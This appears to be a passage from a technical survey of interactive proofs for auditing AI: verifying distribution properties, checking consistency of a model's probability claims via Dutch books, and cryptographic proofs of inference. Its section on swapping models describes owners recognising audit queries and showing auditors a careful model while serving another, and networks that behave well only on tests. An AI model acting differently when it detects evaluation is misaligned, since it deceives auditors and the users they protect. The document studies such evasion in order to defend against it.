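### Why a claim of uniformity takes √N samples

All these protocols use at least √N samples, and Chiesa and Gur prove that no protocol can verify uniformity with fewer, up to a constant factor. Suppose a protocol verifies uniformity with s samples. A tester without a prover can then draw s samples and simulate both the verifier and the prover. The uniform distribution is fully known, so the tester knows what the honest prover would send if D were uniform, and it gives the simulated verifier those messages whatever D is.

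- If D is uniform, this is an honest run of the protocol, so the verifier accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- If D is far from uniform, the imitated prover is simply one of the strategies that a cheating prover could use, so the verifier rejects with probability at least 2/3.

The tester therefore recognizes uniformity from s samples without any help, but s must be at least √(N/3). Suppose D is uniform either on all N outcomes or on a randomly chosen half of them, and in the second case it is at distance ½ from uniform. If no outcome appears twice, the sample has the same distribution in both cases. The sample contains fewer than s²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability at most 2/N, so the chance of any match is below s²/N. The tester must accept in the first case with probability at least 2/3 and in the second with probability at most 1/3, so s²/N must be at least 1/3.

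Herman and Rothblum extend the bound to entropy, support size and distance from uniform. The bound holds however much the parties communicate. Canonne and colleagues point out that it also holds with several provers, because the tester can imitate them all. The argument assumes that the verifier can only draw ordinary samples. Biswas, Bun and colleagues study verifiers that can also choose a set of outcomes and sample from D restricted to that set. This can reduce the number of samples to a power of log N.

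### When the prover has only samples too

The assumption that the prover knows D completely is idealized, since a company usually has to estimate D from data. As with averages, the prover and verifier together need at least as many samples as a tester working alone. For the label-invariant quantities above, that is about N/log N samples, so the honest prover can't manage with fewer than the tester would need.

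This bound doesn't rule out a prover that needs fewer samples when a property is easier to test. One candidate is uniformity on an unknown subset of the outcomes, which a tester can check alone with about N^(2/3) samples, or about 100 million for a trillion outcomes. But in 2025 theorists proved that for an honest prover to save the verifier any samples on this property, its own number of samples has to grow in proportion to N. Goldreich and Rothblum had found properties for which both parties need few samples, but these negative results show that this isn't possible for some very natural properties.

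### Proving a difference

Canonne and colleagues, in their 2026 preprint, avoid the √N bound by reversing the claim. They argue that somebody buying a dataset rarely wants proof that it is uniform, because anyone can generate uniform noise. The seller would rather prove that the data contain some structure, and so are far from uniform. A simple protocol can verify this:

1. The buyer secretly tosses a coin. On heads it draws a record from the dataset, and on tails it picks one of the N possible records uniformly at random.
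2. The buyer sends the record to the seller.
3. The seller guesses how the coin landed. An honest seller says heads if the record's probability in the dataset is at least 1/N.
4. The buyer accepts if the guess is right.

If the dataset is at distance d from uniform, the best strategy for telling the two apart from a single sample succeeds with probability ½ + d/2. The interactive proof that two graphs are not isomorphic uses the same idea, and Herman and Rothblum had already noted in 2022 that it works for distributions with a single sample.

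Repeating the rounds makes the buyer's verdict reliable. Suppose the buyer must accept if d is at least 0.5 and reject if it is at most 0.1. An honest seller is right at least 75% of the time in the first case, and no seller is right more than 55% of the time in the second. If the buyer runs 55 rounds and accepts when at least 65% of the guesses are right, both error probabilities are below 1/3. The number of rounds doesn't depend on N, whereas an unaided tester needs about N/log N samples for the same task.

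The simulation argument fails here because the tester can't imitate the honest seller without knowing which records have probability greater than 1/N, which depends on the unknown distribution D.

The protocol works equally well with any other reference distribution that the buyer can sample. For example, a buyer who wants text unlike a public collection can send the seller documents from either source. When Williams and colleagues had a language model distinguish test conversations from real ones, the model's task was in effect the seller's. A seller can also prove that two columns of a table are not independent. To produce a record with independent columns, the buyer takes the first column from one record and the second from another.

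Canonne and colleagues extend the method to any class of distributions that the buyer can learn from few samples. The buyer first finds the distribution in the class that best fits its own sample, and the seller then proves that the data are far from that distribution. The number of samples needed to show that a distribution isn't monotone grows only with log N, while proving that it is monotone, or close to it, still takes about √N samples.

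This protocol suits a critic who wants to show that a generator repeats itself or that synthetic records are unrealistic. It does not help a developer who claims that the generator is diverse or that the records resemble real ones, because those are claims of similarity.

### Several data holders

A buyer may want data from two companies and need to know that their datasets differ. Each company knows only its own data, so neither alone can tell which dataset a record is more likely to come from. In the two-prover protocol of Canonne and colleagues, the buyer secretly tosses a coin to choose a dataset, draws a record from it and sends the record to both companies. Each replies with the record's approximate probability in its own data. The buyer guesses that the record came from the dataset with the higher probability, and accepts if the guess matches the coin toss.

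If the datasets have the same distribution, the replies contain no information about the coin, so the guess is right half the time even if both companies lie. If the distributions differ, honest replies make the guess right more often. The buyer again needs only a constant number of samples, while an unaided tester needs about N^(2/3). With more companies, the buyer can use the protocol to verify that the datasets don't fall into t groups of similar ones, which takes about t² samples.

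### What the buyer and the seller learn

A seller may not want to reveal much about a dataset before the buyer has paid for it. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. For distributions, Canonne and colleagues require that, whenever the claim is true, someone with only the verifier's sampling access and about as many samples could produce a nearly identical record of the conversation.

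The coin-guessing protocol doesn't quite meet this requirement. An honest seller sometimes guesses wrong, and the buyer can learn from these mistakes which records are unusually rare or common. To prevent this, the buyer sends specially built bundles of records instead of single ones. If the dataset is far from uniform, the seller can identify a bundle almost perfectly. Its answers then nearly always match the buyer's coin, so the buyer learns nothing it couldn't have written down itself. If the dataset is close to uniform, the seller can barely tell the bundles apart. The construction requires the smaller distance to be below the square of the larger, which holds for 0.1 and 0.5.

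The number of records per bundle doesn't depend on N. With the constants in the preprint's proof, a target error of 1/8, and distances of 0.1 and 0.5, each bundle needs about 246,000 records, about half of them from the dataset. Without zero-knowledge, the buyer needs at most 55 records.

The guarantee also covers only buyers who follow the protocol. A dishonest buyer could send the seller any record, such as a particular person's, and learn from the answer whether that record is common in the dataset. Canonne and colleagues leave protection against such buyers as an open problem. In the protocol with two companies, each company learns nothing about the other's data, but the buyer learns the probabilities.

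The buyer may also need to keep its data private. For example, a hospital that uses the √N protocol to check a vendor's claim on its own patients would send their records to the vendor. In the preprint *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026) require the messages and the verdict to be differentially private, which means that adding or removing one patient changes the probability of any conversation by a factor of at most e^κ, apart from a tiny additive term. A smaller κ means more privacy.

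In a public-coin protocol, the verifier's messages don't depend on its samples, so only the verdict can reveal anything about a patient. Du and colleagues show that any such protocol can be made private with about 1/κ times as many samples. For label-invariant properties, they need only about (N/κ)^(2/3) samples. With a billion outcomes and κ = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 4.6 million samples, compared with 10 million for the general method and 1 million without privacy.

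Strong privacy removes the advantage of hidden coins. When κ is at most about 1/√s for s samples, Du and colleagues can turn any private protocol with one message in each direction into a public-coin protocol with about the same complexity. This works because the verifier's message hardly depends on the particular sample, so a prover that knows D can work out what the verifier would probably have sent. Hidden coins do help when κ is at least of order log s, but a κ that large guarantees very little privacy. With 10,000 samples and κ = ln(10,000), one patient's record could make a conversation 10,000 times more likely.

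Du and colleagues also give a private proof that the columns of a table are independent. The prover sends the frequency of each value in each column. These frequencies determine what the whole distribution would be if the columns were independent, and the verifier privately tests its samples against that distribution. For 20 yes-or-no columns, N is about a million, but the prover sends only 40 numbers. The verifier needs about √N samples, and the number also depends on the distance and on κ.

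An earlier version of the preprint claimed a private version of the hash-tree protocol. Du and colleagues withdrew this claim because the verifier asks the prover to reveal the probabilities of outcomes in the verifier's sample, so the prover learns who is in that sample.

### How long the texts can be

A language model's vocabulary may contain about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so there are N = 50,000^L possible texts of L tokens. The table omits constants and the dependence on g.

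| Tokens | Possible texts | Samples with a prover (√N) | Samples without (N/ln N) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50,000 | 220 | 4,600 |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 50,000 | 120 million |
| 3 | 1.3 · 10^14 | 11 million | 3.9 · 10^12 |
| 4 | 6.3 · 10^18 | 2.5 billion | 1.4 · 10^17 |
| 10 | 9.8 · 10^46 | 3.1 · 10^23 | 9 · 10^44 |

The hash-tree protocol's factor of 1/g² makes every number in the third column 100 times larger when g = 0.1. Texts of two tokens then require 5 million samples, and texts of three tokens require more than a billion. The honest prover's work also becomes impractical at about this length. To list the probabilities of all two-token texts, it has to run the model about 50,000 times, once for each possible first token. For three tokens, it needs 2.5 billion runs, and the list takes up about 500 terabytes at four bytes per probability.

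So proving diversity or closeness to a reference is infeasible for a chatbot's free-form answers, and for single tokens an auditor hardly needs a prover. Datasets are a more promising application. Herman and Rothblum's hash-tree protocol also works when there are far more than N possible outcomes, as long as at most N of them occur. For a training set of a billion documents, √N is about 32,000, so with g = 0.1 a buyer acting as verifier needs about 3 million documents to check, for example, how many different documents the set contains. The seller must let the buyer draw these documents at random from the whole set.

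An auditor can also sort texts into a few thousand categories, such as combinations of topic and tone, and study the distribution over those categories. Sorting never increases the distance between two distributions, so the text distributions differ at least as much as the category distributions do. But the text distributions can differ even when the category distributions match.

The √N bound on entropy doesn't apply to an auditor with the model's weights, because the auditor can compute the probability of each text it samples. Entropy is the average of the negative log of these probabilities, so the auditor can estimate it without a prover. Proving that two sources differ doesn't require the weights, and the 55 rounds are enough for texts of any length, provided the prover can tell the sources apart.

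## Checking that a model's probability claims fit together

Some models output probabilities instead of texts or labels. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes an AI system built around such a model, called the Predictor. Given a condition x and a statement y, the Predictor returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability of y if x holds. An operator could ask how likely an accident is if a robot carries out a certain plan, and block the plan if the answer is above 2%.

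Suppose the Predictor estimates a plan's accident risk at 1%, but estimates 5% for the same plan on a wet floor and 3% on a dry floor. The overall risk must lie between the wet-floor and dry-floor risks, so at least one of the three estimates is wrong, and the plan may have passed the 2% limit only because the operator didn't specify the floor's condition. The operator can find this contradiction without any data, but checking the Predictor's calibration would require carrying out many such plans and counting the accidents.

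### Four answers that can't all be right

Contradictions can be harder to see. Suppose a model gives these answers about a group of patients:

- P(flu | fever) = 0.8
- P(flu | no fever) = 0.2
- P(fever | flu) = 0.6
- P(fever | no flu) = 0.4

Each answer is plausible, but no group of patients fits all four. Let a be the share of patients with flu and fever, b the share with flu only, c the share with fever only, and d the share with neither. The odds of flu are a/c among patients with a fever and b/d among the others, and the ratio of these odds is ad/(bc). The odds of fever are a/b among patients with flu and c/d among the others, and their ratio is also ad/(bc), so the two odds ratios must be equal. But the answers about flu give (0.8/0.2) / (0.2/0.8) = 16, and the answers about fever give (0.6/0.4) / (0.4/0.6) = 2.25, so the conditionals are incompatible.

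If x and y can take more than two values, the same test applies to any two values of x and any two of y. Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, a preprint, writes it as

p(x₁|y₁) · p(y₁|x₂) · p(x₂|y₂) · p(y₂|x₁) = p(y₁|x₁) · p(x₁|y₂) · p(y₂|x₂) · p(x₂|y₁).

For the flu model, the left side is 0.1024 and the right side is 0.0144. If all probabilities are positive, the conditionals are compatible exactly when this equation holds for every choice of the four values.

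### Bets that lose in every outcome

Inconsistent probabilities cost money if somebody uses them as prices. Let a ticket for "flu given fever" pay $10 if a patient with a fever has flu and nothing if the patient doesn't. If the patient has no fever, the sale is cancelled. At a probability of 0.8, a fair price is $8. Suppose the model's owner is willing to buy and sell tickets at the prices that follow from its four answers. A bettor then does the following:

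- sells "flu given fever" for $8
- buys "flu given no fever" for $2
- buys "fever given flu" for $6
- sells "fever given no flu" for $4

For any patient, two sales stand and two are cancelled.

| Patient has | Gain on the flu ticket | Gain on the fever ticket | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flu and fever | 8 − 10 = −2 | 10 − 6 = 4 | $2 |
| Flu only | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 − 6 = −6 | $2 |
| Fever only | 8 − 0 = 8 | 4 − 10 = −6 | $2 |
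| Neither | 0 − 2 = −2 | 4 − 0 = 4 | $2 |

The owner loses $2 whatever the patient has. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) restates Bruno de Finetti's 1937 theorem that a list of stated probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when some probability distribution agrees with the whole list.

A sure loss also tells us how wrong the answers must be. With prices equal to the true probabilities, the bettor would break even on average. The average gain of $2 therefore comes entirely from mispricing, and since two tickets are valid for each patient, at least one price must be off by $1 or more. So at least one of the four answers is wrong by at least 0.1, whatever the patients are like. (The bound is exact, because 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3 are consistent answers, and each is 0.1 away from the model's.)

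In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use this relationship to measure inconsistency. Their arbitrage profit is the smallest e such that changing every stated probability by at most e makes the whole list consistent. In one of their examples, a model gives a probability of 0.4000 that a quantity z lies between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it lies between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it lies between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a ticket on each half and sells one on the whole interval gains 0.0334 for sure, or about 0.011 per ticket. Raising the two lower probabilities by this same amount and reducing the highest by it makes them agree.

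### Tables, lists and circuits

The difficulty of checking consistency depends on how the verifier receives the probabilities. With complete tables in which every entry is positive, it is easy. If x and y each have N possible values, the verifier fixes one value of each, x₀ and y₀, and checks the equation for these together with every other pair (x, y). That makes (N − 1)² equations, or about a million for N = 1,000. If they all hold, a joint distribution with both conditionals is

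p(x, y) = C · p(x|y) · p(y|x₀) / p(x₀|y),

where C makes the probabilities add up to 1.

An auditor may instead have a short list of claims about many variables. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) gives the example P(A | B) = 0.5, P(B) = 0.5 and P(A) = 0.1. The first two claims imply that A and B are both true with probability 0.25, but the third says that A is true with probability only 0.1. To check any such list, we can assign an unknown probability to each possible world (a combination of true and false values for the variables) and turn each claim into a linear equation in these unknowns. For example, P(A | B) = 0.5 becomes P(A and B) = 0.5 · P(B).

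Linear programming can find a joint distribution that fits the claims or show that none exists, but 30 yes-or-no variables already have about a billion possible worlds. Theorists showed in 1988 that deciding whether a list of claims is consistent is NP-complete. A consistent list of k claims has a short certificate, because some joint distribution that fits them gives positive probability to at most k + 1 worlds.

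A neural network can answer far more questions than anyone can list. Emerson therefore represents the conditionals as arithmetic circuits, which take x and y as input and compute the probability by adding and multiplying numbers of limited length. With an extra operation for the maximum of two numbers, these circuits can simulate ReLU networks. If all probabilities are positive, deciding whether two such circuits are compatible is co-NP-complete. Here inconsistency has a short certificate, which consists of four values that violate the equation. Anyone can check them with eight queries to the model.

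To prove that the problem is hard, Emerson turns a logical formula φ with n variables into a pair of conditionals. Both x and y are assignments of true or false to the variables.

- Given any y, all 2^n values of x are equally likely.
- Given an x that satisfies φ, all values of y are equally likely.
- Given an x that violates φ, the value y = x is twice as likely as each of the others.

The first line requires x to be independent of y, so the conditionals are compatible only if the probabilities for y don't depend on x either. If every assignment satisfies φ, those probabilities don't depend on x, and the conditionals are compatible. A single violating assignment makes them incompatible. For n = 2, it changes one row of the table from 1/4 in each entry to 2/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5. An efficient compatibility test would therefore efficiently determine whether a formula is true under every assignment,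 which is a co-NP-complete problem.

This proof concerns exact compatibility. With 64 variables, a row for a violating assignment is at total variation distance of only about 2^(−64) from uniform, which is too small for users of the model to notice. The problem can remain hard even with a tolerance for error. Suppose a model gives probability 1 to every clause of a 3-SAT formula. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. In the second case, the clauses have an average probability of at most about 7/8 under any joint distribution, so at least one claim is off by almost 0.125. So it is NP-hard to distinguish a consistent list of claims from one with an arbitrage profit of 0.12.

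### Zeros, and joint distributions without a short description

If some probabilities are zero, the four-value equation is no longer enough. Emerson gives an example from Arnold and Gokhale with three values each for x and y. Write j(1, 2) for the joint probability of x = 1 and y = 2. The conditionals require

j(1, 1) = j(1, 2) = 2 · j(2, 2) = 2 · j(2, 3) = 4 · j(3, 3) = 4 · j(3, 1) = 8 · j(1, 1).

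The conditionals are incompatible because following them for six steps around a loop requires a positive number to equal eight times itself. Checking only the equations with four values would miss this, since they all hold with zero on both sides.

In a circuit with n-bit inputs, the shortest such loop can be exponentially long, and the compatibility problem becomes PSPACE-complete. This holds whether the conditionals must agree everywhere or the joint distribution may avoid a contradiction by giving probability zero to all the cases involved. In theory, a classifier's usual output layer never produces an exact zero, but rounding and hard rules ("a two-year-old can't be a pilot") can.

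A developer might try to prove consistency by handing over the joint distribution. Emerson shows that it may have no short description even though the conditionals do. Let x and y be whole numbers from 0 to 2^n − 1. Apart from the ends of the range, the conditionals are:

- Given x, y equals x with probability 2/3 and x + 1 with probability 1/3.
- Given y, x equals y − 1 with probability 2/3 and y with probability 1/3.

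These conditionals are compatible. The possible pairs form a chain, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2) and so on, and each pair is half as probable as the one before. For n = 3, the chain has 15 pairs, and the last has probability 1/32,767. For n = 64, the denominator of the last probability has about 37 billion billion binary digits, although every conditional probability is 1/3, 2/3, 0 or 1.

Even when two circuits have a joint distribution with reasonably short numbers, they may not have one that is itself a small circuit. Deciding whether they have a small-circuit joint distribution is a problem one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, because it amounts to deciding whether some small circuit passes a local check at all inputs. The problem remains PSPACE-complete if the joint distribution only needs to have reasonably short numbers. If short numbers always came with a small circuit,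 the two problems would be the same and PSPACE would equal that level of the hierarchy, which complexity theorists don't expect. So a developer's failure to supply a compact joint distribution doesn't show that the model is inconsistent.

Emerson concludes that designers of models with many variables face a trade-off between efficient computation, flexibility and consistency. A developer can guarantee consistency by restricting the model to circuits that make exact probability calculations easy, but this sacrifices some flexibility. In 2023, Bruinsma and colleagues described a similar trade-off for neural models of time series. They listed four desirable properties, including consistency, and no known model had all four.

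### Proving approximate consistency

A critic who finds four inconsistent values can publish them as evidence, but a developer who claims that a model is consistent has no such short evidence. *How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (Paradise, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the developer's case. (The preprint was retitled *How to verify probabilistic consistency of predictive models* in August 2026.) According to Couteau and colleagues, the paper gives an interactive PCP that lets a polynomial-time verifier check that a model's conditional probabilities are approximately consistent with some joint distribution. The verifier receives the probability claims as circuits, so it needs a description of the model and not just query access. It needs no samples of real data, because the claims can fit any joint distribution.

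A PCP, or probabilistically checkable proof, is a written proof so redundant that a verifier can check it by reading a few randomly chosen symbols. In an interactive PCP, which Yael Kalai and Ran Raz introduced in 2008, the prover first fixes a proof string. The prover and verifier then exchange messages, and the verifier may read a few symbols of the string. Kalai and Raz showed that for some NP problems, a short exchange allows the string to be much shorter than known PCPs.

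A fixed string suits consistency checks because one joint distribution has to fit all the answers. Without the string, a prover that only has to defend one answer at a time could make up a different joint distribution for each. The following generic scheme, which isn't taken from Paradise and colleagues' preprint, shows how the string and the conversation can work together.

1. The prover writes down the probability of each of the 2^n worlds, in the form of a polynomial over a finite field. The string lists the polynomial's values at all points, not only those that correspond to worlds.
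2. The verifier picks a random question P(A | B) and computes the model's answer from its circuit.
3. The prover states the total probability of the worlds where B holds, and of those where both A and B hold. It proves both totals with the sum-check protocol.
4. At the end of each sum-check, the verifier needs the polynomial's value at one random point, which it reads from the string.
5. The verifier divides the totals and rejects if the result is too far from the model's answer.

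In the alarm network, the verifier could compute the last value of the sum-check protocol from the weights. Here it can't, because only the prover knows the joint distribution, so the string takes the place of the weights. The verifier also has to check that the string is close to a polynomial of low degree, that the probabilities add up to 1 and that none of them is negative. (With negative "probabilities", many inconsistent answers would fit.)

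If all 300 random questions pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that the joint distribution contradicts the model on less than 1% of questions. "Approximately consistent" then involves two tolerances, one for the size of a discrepancy and one for the fraction of questions that may exceed it.

The honest prover in this scheme must write at least one number per world, or about 1.1 trillion numbers for 40 yes-or-no variables. Sending a string much longer than that is impractical, but the prover could commit to one with a hash tree, as in Herman and Rothblum's protocol. The guarantee then holds only against provers with limited computing power.

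A polynomial-time verifier that only interacts with a prover is limited to PSPACE. With access to an exponentially long fixed string, it can verify every problem in NEXP, where yes answers may have exponentially long certificates, such as a joint distribution over 2^n worlds.

For questions without a condition, such as the probability of having both flu and a cough, a much simpler proof is enough. The prover draws worlds from the joint distribution and sends the list. By Hoeffding's inequality, a list of slightly more than

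ln(2k) / (2e²)

worlds can match the probabilities of k events to within e. For k = 2^64 and e = 0.05, that is about 9,000 worlds. The verifier asks the model random questions and compares its answers with the shares in the list. A joint distribution with no short exact description can therefore have a short approximate one.

The list doesn't work for conditions that are rarely true. To estimate P(A | B) to within e, the verifier needs about 1/e² listed worlds where B holds. If B has probability c, the list must contain about 1/(e² · c) worlds. Medical models receive such rare conditions as input. For example, a complete patient record with 64 yes-or-no entries may describe only one patient in the world.

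### Consistency tests on language models

A language model generates text one token at a time, and the probabilities of successive tokens always multiply to give a single joint distribution over texts. But when a user asks for the chance of rain, the model answers by writing a number, and nothing forces the numbers it writes in separate conversations to be consistent. Researchers have tested whether they are.

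*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes testing whether a model's answers are consistent when people can't judge whether they are correct. Its two main tasks are evaluating chess positions and forecasting future events. A person who can't tell whether a chess engine's evaluation is right can still notice when the engine evaluates two equivalent positions differently.

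*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) automates this check for forecasts. Its method generates groups of logically related questions, asks a model for the probability of each, and measures contradictions by the profit a bettor could guarantee from them (arbitrage). If a model gives both the Democratic and the Republican party a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election, a bettor can sell a ticket on each party for $6 that pays $10 if that party wins. The bettor collects $12 and pays out at most $10.

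Small discrepancies may be noise, so Paleka and colleagues also use a statistical test. It assumes that the model's answer for an event with probability T is T plus a random error with variance σ² · T · (1 − T). If σ is 0.05, the sum of the stated probabilities of an event and its opposite has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.035 when T is 0.5, or 0.01 when T is 0.02. A sum of 1.05 is unremarkable in the first case but five standard deviations too high in the second, which is strong evidence of inconsistency.

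The practical advantage of checking consistency is speed, since a forecast about next year can be checked today. To test whether consistency is related to accuracy, Paleka and colleagues also scored forecasts on events that happened after the training data of all the tested models ended. The more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

*Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) tests the consistency of models that predict missing entries in tables. A model can predict an entry a directly, or it can predict a different entry b first, predict a for each possible value of b, and average the results, weighted by the predicted probabilities of b. The two predictions should be the same, and the total variation distance between them measures the inconsistency. Within a dataset, the more accurate models were not systematically more consistent, unlike the forecasters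 that Paleka and colleagues compared. Perhaps those forecasters differed more in general ability, and greater ability would improve both accuracy and consistency.

Language models have mostly done poorly on these checks. Freedman and Toni (2025) applied several established methods for extracting a model's uncertainty to a dataset of claims whose truth is still undetermined, and concluded that the models of the time lacked coherent probabilistic beliefs. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (2026) still reports widespread failures of the law of total probability, the rule that the robot example violates. The test compares a model's estimate for a whole population with its separate estimates for the groups that make it up. Combining the group estimates gave more accurate results than asking about the whole population directly, so when the two conflict in this setting, there is more reason to trust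 the combined estimate.

Several newer tests extend the idea to a model's decisions:

- *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) examines systems that sort texts into a hierarchy of labels. If "refund" and "wrong invoice" are the only kinds of billing problem, their probabilities should add up to that of "billing". The tests also relate such discrepancies to classification accuracy, calibration and errors in routing.
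- *Belief Coherence in Probabilistic Decision Making* (2026) compares stated probabilities with choices. A model that puts the chance of rain at 5% and then cancels every picnic may satisfy all the rules of probability, but its decisions don't fit its forecasts unless it dislikes rain extremely.

All of these tests look for the short certificates of inconsistency, and they can only find contradictions among the answers to the questions they include. Andrews and Sarkar note that adding events to a set can never lower their measure, so a low value on ten questions doesn't guarantee a low value on a hundred. Each question should also go to a separate copy of the model. In a single conversation, the model can adjust its later answers to match its earlier ones, so the result may reveal little about how it answers different users.

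### Consistent and wrong

Suppose 40% of patients have both flu and fever, 10% have only flu, 10% have only fever and 40% have neither. The table compares the flu model with one that swaps "flu" and "no flu" throughout.

| Question | Truth | Inconsistent model | Reversed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(flu given fever) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| P(flu given no fever) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| P(fever given flu) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
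| P(fever given no flu) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The reversed model is consistent, with an odds ratio of 1/16 in both directions, and no set of bets makes money against it for every patient. But each of its answers is off by 0.6. The inconsistent model gets two answers right and the other two wrong by 0.2, so a doctor would be much better off using it.

No consistency test can detect this kind of error, because exchanging "flu" and "no flu" turns one joint distribution into another, so the reversed answers fit together as well as the true ones. Detecting it requires data from actual patients. A bettor who knows the true frequencies could buy a "flu given fever" ticket from the reversed model's owner for $2, although it is worth $8 on average.

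Removing inconsistencies helps a little. If squared error measures accuracy, replacing inconsistent probabilities of events with the nearest consistent ones reduces the total error whatever happens. For example, if a model gives each party in a two-party election a 60% chance of winning, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whichever party wins. Changing both forecasts to 50% reduces this to 0.50. But if one party was almost certain to win, the corrected forecast is still nearly as bad as before.

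This matters if developers train models to be consistent. Andrews proposes using the size of the best Dutch book as a penalty, which can be computed without knowing the correct answers, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also proposes a training objective based on Dutch books. Training can reduce such a penalty to zero without making the model more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who gives probability 1 to a single outcome is perfectly coherent. Similarly, a Predictor certain that no robot would ever cause an accident would be consistent, but the operator would never block a plan.

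## Tying the answers to one fixed model and proving single outputs

An auditor who can only query a model tests whatever program answers the queries. The protocols for averages assume that the company fixed this program before the audit and gives its customers the same one, but they enforce neither condition.

### Swapping the model

A bank could run a fair classifier on the auditor's test applications and a biased one on real applicants. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this fairwashing. A provider could also switch models to save money. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) describes a "lazy" cloud provider that secretly runs a simpler network to reduce its computing load. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that organizations fairly often run a different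 program from the one they claim to run, or are at least suspected of doing so.

To swap models, the owner has to recognize the auditor's queries. Either the auditor's account or the content of the queries alone may be enough. Williams and colleagues used a language model to tell conventional evaluations from real conversations, and it was rarely wrong. An owner with such a detector could almost always show auditors the careful model and use the other model in nearly all real conversations.

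An owner can also adjust the model after the audit. A flexible enough network can keep its outputs on all 250 audited inputs and make twice as many errors elsewhere, so repeating the same 250 queries would not detect the change.

### Committing to the weights

A cryptographic commitment is a short string that ties its author to some data without revealing them. For a network, the data are the weights, and the commitment has two properties:

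- Binding: nobody can feasibly find two different sets of weights that match the same commitment.
- Hiding: the commitment reveals nothing useful about the weights.

The owner can compute a commitment by hashing the weights together with a long random number. The result can be only 256 bits long, however large the network is. The hash tree of Herman and Rothblum is a commitment that also lets whoever made it reveal single entries.

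A commitment alone doesn't show which model produced an answer. The company has to combine it with a proof of inference, which shows that a particular network produces a particular output on a particular input:

1. The company publishes a commitment c to its weights.
2. The auditor then chooses an input x, and the company returns an output y.
3. The company proves that it knows weights that match c and that the network with these weights outputs y on x.
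4. Customers can demand the same kind of proof, checked against the same c.

A zero-knowledge proof keeps the weights secret. Customers don't need a proof for every answer, provided the company has to record its answers before it learns which ones it must prove. As with the labels in query delegation, a few hundred random checks will then probably detect a substitution even if only 1% of the answers came from a different model.

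The commitment has to cover everything that affects the output. Besides the weights, a chatbot's answers depend on the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, on filters, and on the random numbers used to select each token. If the commitment covers only the weights, the company can still change the chatbot's behaviour by rewriting the instructions.

A committed network could still recognize test inputs and behave well only on those, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions tests. Proofs of inference wouldn't detect this, because the same network produces all the answers. The auditor still needs test inputs that the network can't distinguish from real ones.

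Special hardware is an alternative to proofs. Trusted execution environments, which Allen and colleagues describe, are isolated parts of a chip that can certify which program they ran. The user has to trust the manufacturer and assume nobody can tamper with the chip, as Ghodsi and colleagues point out for an older kind of trusted hardware.

### Proving an output layer by layer

Many proofs of inference build on the protocol from *Delegating computation* by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which applies sum-check to one layer at a time, starting from the output. Each sum runs over a layer's neurons rather than all possible inputs to the network, so the honest prover can start from a single run of the network.

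Take a layer with inputs 5 and 6 and the outputs

z₁ = 1·5 + 2·6 = 17 and z₂ = 3·5 + 4·6 = 39.

The prover claims these outputs, and the verifier reduces both claims to a single claim about the inputs.

1. The verifier picks a random number q, say 3, and combines the outputs into (1 − q)·17 + q·39 = 83. If the prover had claimed 40 instead of 39, it would now have to defend 86.
2. Combining the two rows of weights in the same way gives 7 and 8, so 7·5 + 8·6 must equal 83. These two products are the values of (7 + X)·(5 + X) at X = 0 and X = 1. The prover sends this polynomial as 35 + 12X + X², and the verifier checks that 35 + 48 = 83.
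3. The verifier picks a random X, say 2, where the polynomial equals 63. It computes 7 + 2 = 9 from the weights. The prover is left with the claim that 5 + X, the polynomial for the layer's inputs, equals 7 at this point.

These inputs are the outputs of the previous layer, so the parties repeat the procedure until they reach the network's input, which the verifier knows. As in the sum-check example, they calculate modulo a large prime. A layer with 1,024 inputs takes 10 rounds. If the weights are secret, the verifier can't compute the 9 itself, so the company reveals this one value and proves that it is consistent with the commitment.

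SafetyNets, which Ghodsi and colleagues believe was the first system of this kind for deep networks, gives the weights to both parties. The verifier checks a batch of inputs together, and this took 8 to 80 times less computing time than running the network. Generating the proof added less than 5% to the server's work, and the parties exchanged less than 8 kilobytes. With a prime near 2^61, a wrong result passes with probability below 2^(−30).

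But these networks had three or four layers, recognized handwritten digits and speech sounds, and squared each neuron's value instead of applying ReLU, which isn't a polynomial. Each layer gets its own sum-check, so the polynomials keep a low degree however many layers there are.

Proofs for language models take far longer. Anchuri and colleagues put the overhead of general-purpose cryptographic proofs at a factor of 1,000 or more. They report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes about 15 minutes to prove one inference for a model with up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving the 250 outputs an auditor needs for the 5% claim would take about 63 hours, and proving every answer of a popular chatbot would be impractical.

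### Rounding errors

These proofs use exact integer arithmetic, while networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every step. SafetyNets therefore scales the inputs and weights and rounds them to integers. Its proof then applies to the rounded network, whose answers may occasionally differ from the original's.

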